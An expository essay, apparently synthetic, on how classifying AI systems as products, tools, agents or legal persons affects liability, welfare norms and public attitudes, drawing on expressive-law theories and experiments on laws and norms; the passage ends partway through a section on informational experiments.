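# How the Legal Classification of AI Systems Affects Safety and Welfare Norms

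## The legal categories and what each one decides

The legal classification of an AI system is the category in which a statute or court places it, and it determines which rules apply. Most discussion concerns four categories. A product is something a company makes and distributes commercially, and the maker can be liable for its defects. A tool is an instrument whose effects the law attributes to the person or company using it. An agent acts on behalf of another. An entity has a status of its own.

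*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveys the field and finds that the law has so far treated AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. Objects have no rights or duties, and when one causes harm, courts look for a person who is responsible. People disagree about whether this should continue, partly because AI systems now act with little supervision and partly because some future system might have interests of its own. Much of the disagreement is about whether the classification changes how developers build AI, how courts assign blame and how people treat the systems they use.

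### One injury under four labels

Suppose a pharmacy licenses a chatbot from an AI developer and puts it on its website. A customer asks whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot says she can, so she takes them and spends a week in hospital. Her lawsuit will differ considerably depending on how the law classifies the chatbot.

If the chatbot is a product, the customer sues the developer. For injuries, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The customer has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, which makes this a rule of strict liability. Its counterpart is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom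 the defendant owed that care.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. A private claimant could easily fail to prove this about a large neural network, so the directive shifts some of the burden to the developer. Once the customer has made a plausible case, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, but she can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the developer rebuts the presumption. The developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It cannot limit this liability through its terms of service or any other contract. If the pharmacy had put its own name on the chatbot, it would count as a manufacturer too.

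Product lawyers distinguish design defects from manufacturing defects, which are mistakes in making a particular copy. A bottle may explode because it left the factory cracked, which is a manufacturing defect, or because every bottle of that type is designed with glass that is too thin. Software seldom has manufacturing defects, since customers generally receive the same code. A complaint about a chatbot's advice is therefore usually about design, on the grounds that the developer should have trained, filtered or tested the model differently.

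The category also determines which losses count. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If the chatbot had been a banking assistant that lost the customer's savings, she would have had no claim under the directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money.

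If the chatbot is a tool, the focus shifts to the pharmacy that used it. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) uses the comparison of a hammer. The customer would normally have to show that the pharmacy was negligent, for example by choosing an unsuitable system or never checking its answers. If the pharmacy had been careful, she would lose and bear the cost herself. Someone who consults a general-purpose chatbot at home is in a worse position, because she is the tool's user. Alexander and colleagues read the company's motion to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over a companion chatbot, as implying that the user was responsible.

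An agent in law acts for a principal, who agrees to the arrangement, keeps control over it and takes on the legal effects of what the agent does. If the chatbot were the pharmacy's agent, the customer would sue the pharmacy as principal, and the pharmacy could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. She would have to prove that answering such questions was part of the chatbot's job and that the answer fell below the standard for that job. American agency law, however, reserves the role of agent for persons and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The industry calls software that acts by itself to reach a goal an "AI agent", but the term does not change the software's legal status. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the technical and legal ideas of an agent match only in part. Computer scientists have good methods for keeping a system to its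 principal's wishes, but they have done much less on loyalty and on third parties who deal with the agent, such as the pharmacy's customer.

"Entity" is the loosest of the labels. In its clearest form it means legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights or duties in one's own name, as human beings and companies do. If the chatbot were a legal person, the customer could sue it directly. What she had to prove would depend on the duties the legislature had given it, and she could recover no more than the chatbot owned. Kurki notes that an AI system would need to be able to own property before it could pay compensation. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) favours a limited form of AI personhood and likewise cites scholars who would require such systems to hold assets that a court could seize.

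| Label | Whom the customer sues | What she must prove | Who pays | Can the chatbot's own interests count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The developer | A defect, damage and a causal link | The developer | Not through this label |
| Tool | The pharmacy | Carelessness by the pharmacy that caused the injury | The pharmacy | Not through this label |
| Agent | The pharmacy, as principal | A wrongful answer within the chatbot's job | The pharmacy | Not through this label |
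| Entity (as a legal person) | The chatbot | Breach of a duty that the law gave the chatbot | The chatbot, from its own assets | Yes, if its status includes protections |

The last column needs careful reading. Animal welfare laws protect animals even though the law classes them as objects, as Alexander and colleagues point out, so a legislature could restrict the mistreatment of AI systems without reclassifying them. Legal personhood also doesn't imply concern for the person's feelings, since companies are legal persons even though nobody thinks they can suffer.

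The usual argument for going beyond the existing legal categories is that they leave nobody responsible for some harms. *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, 2021) describes a choice between two bad outcomes when an autonomous system does something that no human intended or could reasonably have prevented: either the law holds a human accountable anyway, or nobody is accountable. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) argues that strict liability, product liability and vicarious liability (such as an employer's liability for an employee) can all assign responsibility without making the AI system a person. Baeyaert concedes that these doctrines work best with an identifiable defendant and a clear chain of causation, which may be missing where many companies contribute to one system. The pharmacy case has both, and strict liability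 covers most of it because the developer can be liable even if it was careful. However, the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge can still leave nobody liable for some of the harm.

### Several labels at once

More than one of the four labels can apply to the same software, because different branches of law classify it for different purposes. The pharmacy's chatbot may be a product when it injures someone. It is closer to a tool when the pharmacy uses it to draw a picture for a leaflet, because an AI system cannot hold copyright, so any right in the picture has to belong to a human or a company. When the chatbot takes an order, it may be an "electronic agent". Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms.

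An electronic agent is a machine that the law treats as the tool of the person who deploys it. Despite the name, it is not an agent in the legal sense. The statute only has to make the contract binding, which doesn't require a theory of what the software is.

Claims can also overlap. The European Union's directive preserves claims under national law for breach of contract and for fault. The injured customer could therefore bring two claims over the same answer, treating the chatbot as a product in her claim against the developer and as a tool in her claim against the pharmacy.

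### Persons and things

The labels rest on an older division. On the traditional account, everything the law deals with is either a person, which can hold rights and duties, or a thing, which cannot. Products and tools are things. In 2015, a New York judge ruling in a case brought by the Nonhuman Rights Project called this classification "all-or-nothing".

Alexander and colleagues trace the division between persons and things to ancient Rome. Kurki thinks this common view is probably a misreading. The Roman jurist Gaius did arrange his textbook under persons, things and actions, but he discussed slaves under both persons and things, which makes little sense if the headings were meant to exclude each other. Kurki credits the strict version to later scholars, beginning with Renaissance humanists such as Hugues Doneau. Kant, Hegel and the German jurist Savigny gave it prominence, and John Austin,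 who had studied in Bonn, brought it into English-speaking legal thought. If Kurki is right, scholars introduced the rule that there is no middle ground fairly recently, so it has less authority against new categories than its supposed age suggests.

The word "person" also covers two different things. Alexander and colleagues call a company a fictional person. The law creates it because it is useful, gives it whatever rights suit that purpose, and can dissolve it or disregard it and hold the people behind it liable. A human being is a non-fictional person, whom the law recognises but does not create, and whose basic rights rest on what humans are. A proposal to "give AI rights" may follow either model. Under the company model, the rights would depend on what arrangement works best for everyone else, while under the human model they would depend on what the AI system deserves.

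### Personhood in parts

Most lawyers have defined a legal person as any holder of legal rights or duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), a study of the Idaho and Utah statutes that deny personhood to AI, traces this orthodox theory to the early twentieth-century jurists John Chipman Gray and John Salmond. The theory is simple, but it conflicts with how the law treats infants and animals. One school of thought holds that a right protects its holder's choices. Infants cannot make the relevant choices, so they would have no rights and would not be persons, yet every modern legal system recognizes them as persons. The rival school holds that a right protects its holder's interests. Cruelty laws protect some interests of animals, so animals would have rights and be persons, yet courts keep ruling that they are not.

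Kurki escapes the difficulty by treating personhood as a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers, which he calls incidents. Some of them require no action from the holder:

- protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity
- the capacity to own property, and the guarantee that nobody can own the holder
- standing in court, and recognition as the victim of a crime or other legal wrong

Some incidents of legal personhood require action, chiefly the power to make contracts and manage one's own affairs, and liability for what one does. An adult normally has all the incidents. An infant has only those that require no action, and a representative exercises them. Enslaved people in the United States had almost none of the benefits, yet courts held them criminally responsible. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood, which depends on how many incidents a being has and of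 what kind.

Under a Virginia statute, a delivery robot's status differs between the two theories. The statute grants a robot on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Read literally, this makes the robot a legal person under the orthodox theory. Kurki doubts the literal reading because the same statute grants rights to bicycles, and he takes the wording as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules. Even if the robot does hold a few rights, it is not a legal person under the bundle theory because it lacks nearly everything else in the bundle. For example, a driver who crushed it would presumably compensate the owner.

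Legal personhood is a bundle of separable rights and duties, so a legislature could grant an AI system some of them and withhold the rest. Kurki suggests three scales for describing such a grant: how far the system has rights, duties and assets separate from its owner's; how far it can make binding transactions that nobody else may cancel; and how far it, rather than someone else, is responsible for harm. A trading program might rank high on the second scale and at zero on the third. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and recommends combining these rights and duties differently for different kinds of AI, using ships and rivers as models. An ownerless AI agent that causes harm needs obligations of its own, as a ship has, whereas a river is made a legal person so that others owe it duties.

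The bundle theory blurs the border between persons and non-persons, as Kurki admits. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has proposed keeping the simplicity of the older view by defining persons as holders of fundamental rights. Alexander and colleagues object to any hybrid status. They expect mixed statuses for AI to make the law incoherent and cite slavery, which treated people as persons for some purposes and as property for others. But slavery is a special case because the people it classed as property were owed full personhood all along. Infants also hold only part of the bundle, and this causes no comparable problems. A partial status seems to become unstable mainly when it conflicts with what its holder is owed, and nobody yet knows what AI systems are owed.

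### Moral status is a separate question

That uncertainty is about moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake and not only for the sake of others. Sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, is often taken as a basis for moral status. AI welfare refers both to the interests an AI system would have if it had moral status and to the measures people take in case it does.

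Brensing separates moral status, which concerns what we owe to a being, from legal agency, which concerns how we organise responsibility. He defines legal agency as the capacity to hold rights, bear duties, make contracts or be liable. Human beings ordinarily have both status and agency, but animals may have only moral status, and companies have only legal agency. A court could therefore hold an AI system liable without implying that it can feel anything, and a legislature could protect a sentient system without letting it sign contracts.

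The separation is not quite complete. Kurki's chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) argues that only an AI system that matters for its own sake could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant. Any other system could be a legal person only because of what it can do. A law that gave AI systems protections but no tasks or duties would therefore be hard to explain unless lawmakers thought the systems mattered morally.

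### Consequences and messages

A legal label can influence conduct in two ways. It has an incentive effect when people change their conduct because of the penalties, payments or duties the law attaches. For example, a developer might test a chatbot more thoroughly because injured users can now sue without proving carelessness. A label has an expressive effect when the law's message, apart from its penalties, changes beliefs, norms or conduct. Users might stop confiding in the chatbot, for instance, because the law classifies it as a product and they have come to see it as one.

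Legal classification could affect the conduct of developers, users and courts. Developers decide how much to test, what to warn about and how human to make a system seem, and incentives affect them most directly because they may be held financially liable. Users decide how far to trust a system and how to treat it. Few will ever be penalised for either, so a label would affect them mostly through the message it sends or through the products that developers build in response. A judge who applies product law to a chatbot is following a rule, so the label's message would influence courts only where the rule leaves room for judgement, for instance in how a judge or jury divides the blame between a company and a user.

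Most laws work both through enforcement and as symbols. Liebman observes that personhood for animals would symbolize higher status and also carry enforceable rights, and the same would hold for AI. The two effects are hard to separate. If developers of companion chatbots stopped giving them names and life stories a year after the European rules took effect, fear of lawsuits could explain the change. So could a shift in public taste, if people had begun to regard chatbots as appliances and developers were following their customers. Because both explanations start from the same law, the timing would not show which was right. The two effects can also reinforce each other. A large damages award penalizes the defendant and publicly expresses disapproval, and a later jury that shares the disapproval may award more.

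To separate the effects of a law's message from those of its consequences, a researcher needs a case where only one of the two changes. In a possible example from Kurki, a legislature that wants to protect a mountain can either make it a legal person or leave it a thing and give the same powers to a management body. Kurki expects the two arrangements to work similarly in practice, though their symbolic effects might differ. If visitors took better care of the mountain when it was a legal person, penalties would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

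## How a law can change norms without punishing anyone

Lawyers and economists have proposed several theories of "expressive law", which try to explain how a law could change behaviour without the threat of punishment. They were mostly reacting to the usual economic account, in which a law changes behaviour by changing people's incentives. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, accepts that sanctions are powerful and objects only that economists had come to study little else.

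These explanations are all causal claims. Some philosophers separately hold that a law can be wrong because of what it expresses, even if it never changes anyone's behaviour.

### A statement of values

Sunstein's *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) distinguishes the use of law for "making statements" from its use for controlling behaviour directly, and asks how lawmakers might design such statements to change social norms. For example, a town may require owners to clean up after their dogs but hardly ever fine anyone. Even so, a resident who used to keep quiet can now object to a neighbour's mess without seeming fussy, and the neighbour knows that the objection is reasonable.

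Sunstein argues that lawmakers should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems, so it matters how such statements produce their effects. It isn't obvious why anyone would adopt a value because a legislature announced it, and most later theories offer explanations that don't assume people do.

### Information about what other people think

People are often wrong about what their neighbours approve of. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) cites an experiment in which Saudi men underestimated how many other men accepted wives working outside the home. When the researchers corrected the mistake, more of the men allowed their own wives to work. A new law could have a similar effect. McAdams suggests that legislation can signal public approval or disapproval, since legislators have good reason to know what voters think, and that people who care about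 approval will adjust their behaviour.

How much anyone learns depends on how surprising the law is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount. Suppose a chatbot user has no idea whether most people see AI as a mere object, and puts the probability at 0.5. Her state then passes a bill declaring that it is one. She thinks such a bill would pass with probability 0.9 if most people held this view and 0.3 if they did not. The probability that they hold it and the bill passes is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that they don't and it passes anyway is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Her new belief is the first figure as a share of the total:

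0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

Now suppose she thinks the bill had a 0.8 chance of passing even if most people disagreed with it, perhaps because an industry lobbied for it and nobody in the legislature cared enough to object. The calculation becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. She learns almost nothing about public opinion from the law's passage because she thought it was likely to pass either way.

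With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a failed bill would have lowered her belief from 0.5 to 0.125, a larger change than if it had passed. The two possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, average 0.5, which is where she started. Legislators therefore can't count on a bill to move a careful observer in the direction they want. But few people are this careful. Bills that die in committee seldom make the news, and someone who hears only about the bills that pass, and doesn't account for the others, will drift towards believing whatever legislatures tend to declare.

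The calculation also treats "most people" as a single audience. Nadler (2017) argues that a person's response to a law depends on the groups they are committed to. A user whose friends despise the legislature may learn from the bill what outsiders think without feeling pressure to agree.

Laws can convey facts as well as opinions. A ban on smoking indoors might persuade people that second-hand smoke is dangerous, because they assume legislators have heard the evidence. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, citizens also use the size of a penalty to infer something the government knows and they don't. If citizens are unsure how much an act harms others, a government that wants compliance sets a tougher penalty than it otherwise would, since severity suggests serious harm. If they are unsure how well other people behave, and most people actually behave well, it sets a milder penalty, since a huge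 fine for littering, for example, might suggest that everybody litters.

### A focal point

A law can sometimes change behavior just by changing what people expect others to do. If a country had no custom about which side of the road to use, the government could announce "drive on the right" without threatening to punish anyone. Drivers would expect each other to comply, so they would have a selfish reason to comply themselves. The announcement creates a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for people to coordinate on it without discussion.

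McAdams extends the idea to cases where people's interests partly conflict, using the Hawk-Dove game. Two people want the same pile of firewood, and each can fight for it or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 1, and if both fight, each gets −2. When nothing distinguishes the players, people settle into giving way two-thirds of the time. Fighting and giving way then both earn 2/3 on average, so nobody gains by switching. But both players fight in one encounter out of nine.

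Now suppose that everyone recognises one player as the "possessor" of the wood and the other as the "challenger". They can settle on a convention in which possessors are prepared to fight and challengers give way. The fights stop, and someone who is the possessor half the time earns an average of 1 instead of 2/3, even though the payoff for each outcome is unchanged. Natural labels are often vague, and it is hard to say, for example, who possesses an animal that has wandered off. A court or statute can supply a missing label or clarify a vague one, and McAdams concludes that law may be able to "change behavior merely by describing it". This is the proposed mechanism closest to legal classification.

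Focal points have limits. An existing convention is already a focal point, so an unenforced order to drive on the left would probably achieve nothing in a country that drives on the right. Coordination also doesn't help when someone gains by misbehaving regardless of what others do. Drivers who know the convention will still cross to the wrong side for a good parking space, and McAdams thinks the state needs sanctions for them.

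### A felt duty to obey

Some people obey a law just because it is the law. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, attribute this idea to the legal scholar Robert Cooter, among others. A general norm of obedience leads people to see legal acts as appropriate and illegal ones as inappropriate, so each new rule gains some support as soon as it passes.

In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Cooter also describes how a norm can become part of someone's own values. A person who internalizes a norm attaches a psychological penalty, which most people would call guilt, to breaking it. Cooter argues that this can be rational if it leaves the person better off by both their old preferences and their new ones. For instance, a trader who could not bring herself to cheat might attract more customers, which she would value both before and after the change.

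A duty to obey the law cannot be the whole explanation, because it should support every law equally, yet many people who would never shoplift drive a little over the speed limit.

### A line that reveals character

A shopkeeper who sells beer to a customer the day before his eighteenth birthday does about as much harm as one who sells it to him the day after. Yet people may think much worse of the first shopkeeper. Lane and colleagues explain this with a model adapted from earlier work by Bénabou and Tirole. In it, someone comes across an opportunity to gain at other people's expense and either takes it or leaves it. The person's utility, meaning how good the outcome is by their own lights, is

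u = (t − pK·[illegal] − θx)·a + E(θ | what others observe)

For the shopkeeper, the symbols mean the following:

- a is 1 if she makes the sale and 0 if she refuses, so everything in the first pair of brackets disappears when she refuses.
- t is her profit from the sale.
- p is the probability that the authorities catch her breaking the law, and K is the penalty.
- [illegal] is 1 if the sale is against the law and 0 if it is not.
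- x is the harm that the sale does to others.
- θ (theta) is how much she minds causing harm. Only she knows her own θ.
- E(θ | what others observe) is other people's best estimate of her θ, given what they can see. This is her esteem.

Two audiences form this estimate. People close to the shopkeeper see whom she serves, while strangers see only whether she has a criminal record.

Without a legal drinking age, onlookers' esteem for shopkeepers who sell alcohol falls gradually as the customers get younger, because younger customers come to slightly more harm and slightly fewer considerate shopkeepers serve them. With a legal drinking age, a shopkeeper who sells to anyone below it risks a penalty and a record. The profit and the harm are nearly the same just below that age as just above it, so anyone who still sells despite the risk must care noticeably less about harm than shopkeepers who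 sell just within the law. Onlookers can work this out, so their esteem drops sharply at the legal age.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the drop. Suppose the values of θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the profit is 1.3 and the harm is 1. If the sale is legal, every shopkeeper with θ below 0.8 sells. At 0.8 the two choices tie, because selling brings 1.3 − 0.8 plus esteem of 0.4, the average θ among sellers, while refusing brings esteem of 0.9, the average among those who refuse. Strangers think the same of the shopkeeper either way. Now suppose the sale is illegal, with an even chance of conviction and a fine of 0.4, and strangers assign an esteem of 0.6 to anyone without a record. Only shopkeepers with θ below 0.4 still sell. The people around a seller now estimate her θ at 0.2, half their estimate for someone who legally sold to a customer one day older. If a court convicts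 her, strangers also lower their estimate to 0.2.

Part of the drop would remain without a fine (K = 0). A conviction would still damage a seller's reputation among strangers, and that damage alone would lower sellers' esteem among people close to them from 0.4 to about 0.33. If nobody could be convicted either (p = 0), there would be no drop. Lane and colleagues also show that the drop is smaller when the authorities are lenient, when people can break the law by accident, or when violations are hard to measure.

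In this model the law changes norms just by drawing a line that everyone can see, without giving anyone information about harm or public opinion. This makes the theory unusually easy to test, because without the law there would be no reason for opinion to change abruptly on someone's eighteenth birthday. Lane and colleagues ran experiments to look for such jumps.

### Laws that go too far at once

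A stricter law can also reduce compliance. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) model people who choose how much to engage in a harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meet a partner at random. People dislike behaving very differently from their partners, and they suffer from other people's bad behaviour. The law sets an upper limit on the behaviour. The authorities detect few violations on their own, so they rely on reports from partners. In the model, lawbreakers don't report anyone because an investigation might expose them too.

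Suppose the authorities detect 5% of violations unaided and every law-abiding partner reports the rest. If 20% of people exceed the limit, a violator faces an 81% chance of detection. If the legislature sets the limit so low that 80% exceed it, the chance falls to 24%. More people then find it worthwhile to break the law, which leaves even fewer to report violations. An abrupt law that conflicts strongly with existing norms can therefore backfire. Higher fines reduce the number of lawbreakers in the model, but the remaining lawbreakers behave worse because they expect to deal with one another.

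Tightening a law gradually works better than tightening it all at once. Each small step leaves most people within the law and willing to report those who break it, and their behaviour becomes the norm that the next generation starts from. Acemoglu and Jackson use "norm" to mean the behaviour that people expect from one another, whether or not anyone approves of it. Their example of gradual tightening is smoking bans, which began with public places such as restaurants, cinemas and bars and later reached offices. They also contrast Greece, where an estimated 30% of taxes went unpaid in 2011, with the United Kingdom, where the estimate was 7%. This contrast fits their model but is weak evidence for it, since the two countries differ in many other ways.

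### From conduct to classification

These theories mostly concern laws about conduct, such as rules on driving or selling alcohol. A legislature that classifies AI systems as products says what they are, at least for legal purposes, without telling their users how to behave. Some of the mechanisms apply to this kind of law more easily than others.

Sunstein's theory needs the least adjustment because it concerns the attitudes that law expresses, and a classification can express an attitude towards AI. But that attitude does not settle how people should treat AI. The law treats animals as objects and still forbids cruelty to them. Similarly, someone who accepts that a chatbot is an object must still decide whether it is acceptable to scream at it or let a child do so.

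The information mechanism also carries over, since Bayes' rule applies to beliefs of any kind. However, the chatbot user must now take the extra step of inferring what people would condemn from what they believe, which weakens the effect. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that other people would disapprove of screaming at a chatbot if most of them see AI as an object, and a 0.5 chance if they don't. If the bill's passage raises her belief that most people see AI as an object by 25 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.75, her estimate of the overall chance of disapproval falls by only 7.5 points, from 0.35 to 0.275.

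People can learn little about public opinion from many legal classifications of AI. The European Union treats software as a product so that injured people can claim compensation, and it could have done so whatever Europeans thought AI was. A bill that only declares the legal status of AI systems is better evidence of public opinion, provided it could have failed. But it is poor evidence of whether an AI system can feel, because legislators have no special knowledge of that, even if they know more than the public about the dangers of smoke.

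Focal points matter where people need to agree on how to treat an AI system. If two companies' software agents strike a deal, each company wants to know whether the other will regard it as binding, and both can look to a statute on electronic agents for the same answer. Focal points may also help settle blame. When a pharmacy's chatbot injures a customer, the pharmacy and the developer may each prefer to settle, but only if the other pays most of the bill. As in the dispute over firewood, one side has to give way, and classifying the chatbot as a "product" could lead the developer to do so before any court has ruled. A person alone with a chatbot has nobody to coordinate with, so focal points have little bearing on how people treat AI in private.

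The duty to obey applies only to commands, and a bare definition contains none. People who defer to the law about what to do might also defer to it about what things are, but that is a further psychological assumption that is not part of Cooter's theory.

The character model has a similar problem. Nobody can break a definition, so p and K are both zero and there is no line at which esteem could drop. But a classification can bring conduct rules with it. If a legislature gave AI systems a status that included protection from abuse, abusing one would become illegal and the model would apply as it does to the shopkeeper. A classification could also change x, the harm people think an act does. If it persuaded them that AI systems cannot be harmed, screaming at one would reveal less about a person's character, and onlookers would have less reason to mind. This would work only if people believed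 the legislature on that factual question.

Acemoglu and Jackson's result applies to any duties that come with the new status. If a legislature made all chatbots legal persons overnight and banned cruelty to them, enforcement would depend on reports from users, and few would report something they saw as harmless and did themselves. A legislature that wanted to protect AI systems could instead add one protection at a time, starting by banning treatment that most people already dislike.

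## What studies find about laws and norms

Laws often follow public opinion, which makes it hard to measure their effect on opinion. If a survey finds that disapproval of smacking children is higher in countries that ban it, the bans may have changed people's minds, or legislators may have passed them because voters already disapproved. Something else can also change both law and opinion. For example, news that second-hand smoke causes disease could turn people against smoking in restaurants and lead to a ban in the same year.

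Researchers therefore look for comparisons where little differs except the law. Some compare acts that fall just on either side of a legal threshold. Others survey people shortly before and after a court ruling, or tell a randomly chosen half of their participants about a law.

Studies also vary in whether they measure perceived norms (what people think others approve of), private attitudes (what people themselves approve of), or conduct (what people do). These can differ within one person. After a ban on smacking, for example, a father might conclude that his neighbours disapprove of it, still think it harmless, and stop doing it only when they can see him.

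### Jumps at legal thresholds

In experiments published in 2023, Lane and colleagues tested whether opinions change suddenly at legal thresholds, where an act's legality changes but the harm it does barely differs. About 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China took part. In one story, a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth known locally as a vandal. Some participants read that the youth is 18 years and one month old, and others that he is 17 years and eleven months. The other stories concern the age of consent, undeclared cash at customs, drink driving and speeding. Each participant read only one version of each story.

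In the main British experiment, with 1,248 people, Lane and colleagues asked how appropriate the behaviour was. They scored the four possible answers from +1 for "very appropriate" to −1 for "very inappropriate". Most participants had a chance of winning £30 if they matched the most common answer, which rewarded them for reporting the norm instead of their own opinion.

At the drinking age, the average score dropped by 0.86 to 1.10, depending on the sample and method. This is well over the 0.67 gap between neighbouring answers. The drop was 0.74 to 0.96 at the age of consent and 0.86 to 0.97 at the limit for undeclared cash. A few more months or euros on the same side of a legal limit hardly changed the score.

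The driving laws had weaker effects. Scores already declined gradually as speed or blood alcohol rose. After the researchers adjusted for this, the drops at the legal limits in the general population were about half as large as those for the other three laws. Among students, the speed limit had no statistically detectable effect. Participants tended to think that people break driving laws by accident and that the police cannot measure these offences accurately, and the researchers' theory predicts a smaller drop in such cases. Speeding laws can have stronger effects, though. Among 248 students in China, speeding produced one of the two largest drops, while drink driving produced no detectable drop.

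Participants who wanted the £30 might have ignored the norm and just called legal acts appropriate and illegal acts inappropriate. Lane and colleagues therefore asked one group for their own opinions, with no reward for agreeing, and paid a second group to guess the first group's most common answer. The drops were similar in both groups, so the reward does not explain them. The result also shows that the law had affected private attitudes, at least towards acts close to the legal line.

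Another 1,554 people read stories that contained a second, invented threshold. In the speeding story, the driver remembers a petition to raise the motorway limit from 70 to 75 miles per hour, on the grounds that driving is appropriate up to 75 and inappropriate above it. If participants had only needed a number to coordinate on, scores should also have dropped at 75. In seven of ten such tests, the invented threshold had no statistically significant effect. In one test of the cash story, it had a quarter of the effect of the legal limit, and in one test of the speeding story, scores rose slightly. But in one of the two drink-driving tests, a limit proposed by a panel of scientists had about as much effect as the legal one, so people judging drink driving may be responding to expert advice about danger more than to the law.

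Another 2,767 people judged the characters in the stories instead of their acts. They thought someone who had barely broken the law was less likely to keep a promise or return excess change than someone who had barely stayed within it. The difference was smaller for volunteering at a charity. These answers fit the theory that a legal line matters because crossing it reveals character.

Later experiments have reproduced the main result. In *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) showed similar stories to more than 4,000 people in Florida and Texas, adding laws on guns, marijuana, casinos and the minimum wage. They also varied the race or gender of the people in the stories. The law generally had a strong effect, and this effect differed by race or gender in only one of twelve stories, where people condemned illegal gun possession more when the owner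 was black.

*Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,913 people. The law changed perceived norms most when the situation was morally unclear, and had less effect when participants received more information relevant to whether the act was right.

All these experiments isolate the law's effect well, but only near the legal cutoff. For example, they cannot show whether a drinking age changes what people think of selling alcohol to a fifteen-year-old. They also concern laws that carry penalties, which a legal classification alone does not.

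### Rulings and a lockdown

To find out whether a new law changes opinion, researchers have to survey people before and after it takes effect. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around June 2015, when the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not reliably change. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern.

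Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment before the ruling. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, more than 1,600 people read an article about the case that said a favourable ruling was either likely or unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling perceived more public support, and their own attitudes were more favourable too. In Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggests that private opinions are harder to shift because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones. That would explain the survey result but not the experimental one. Perhaps an article can shift attitudes for a few minutes but not for months.

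A ruling can also shift perceived norms in the opposite direction. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues studied the 2022 Dobbs decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. They surveyed people shortly before a draft of the decision unexpectedly leaked, again after the leak, and again after the ruling. They interviewed some participants in every round (5,489 interviews in all) and also compared separate samples from each round (10,107 interviews).

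After the ruling, perceived public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among the repeat participants and by 2.0 points in the separate samples. Clark and colleagues attribute this to heavy coverage of people who opposed the ruling, including polls that circulated on Twitter. They asked about perceived norms only from the second round onwards, so they could not measure any effect of the leak. Private attitudes changed little. Moral opposition to abortion stayed the same, and personal support for legal access rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples but did not detectably change among the repeat participants.

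The ruling, in a case about abortion at 15 weeks of pregnancy, seems to have influenced one factual belief. People's average estimate of when a fetus could survive outside the womb was above 15 weeks before the ruling and below 15 weeks afterwards. This is relevant to the earlier question of whether people would believe a legislature about the nature of AI. But people may have picked up the number 15 because they kept hearing it, and a law on whether AI can feel would include no comparable number.

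Opinions of the Court changed the most. Between the first and last rounds, its perceived legitimacy fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose among Republicans. People who dislike a ruling may therefore trust the next one less, which would weaken any message it conveys.

*How Laws Affect the Perception of Norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2021) used daily surveys to follow opinions on social distancing in Britain. It found that the 2020 lockdown greatly changed what people thought others considered appropriate, bringing it closer to what the law required. Most of the effect came from the law correcting, at least in part, people's mistaken beliefs about the existing norm. A VoxEU article on the study adds that enforcement was weaker in Britain than in other countries, which left less scope for the law to change the norm itself.

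Even with daily data, surveys of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of a law from the effect of the events around it. A pandemic produces alarming news every day, and a Supreme Court ruling sets off celebrations and protests. Lane and colleagues raise this objection to all studies that rely on a change in the law, since the public debate may have changed norms by itself. The Dobbs result strengthens the objection, because the debate and the law seem to have pushed norms in opposite directions, and perceived norms moved in the direction of the debate.

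### Telling people about a law

Experimenters can avoid the problem by randomly choosing who hears about a law. Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, had data-entry workers transcribe news reports of either progressive or conservative American court decisions on obscenity. Exposure to the progressive decisions made workers' sexual attitudes more liberal and shifted their perceptions of the norm, but did not change their reported behaviour.

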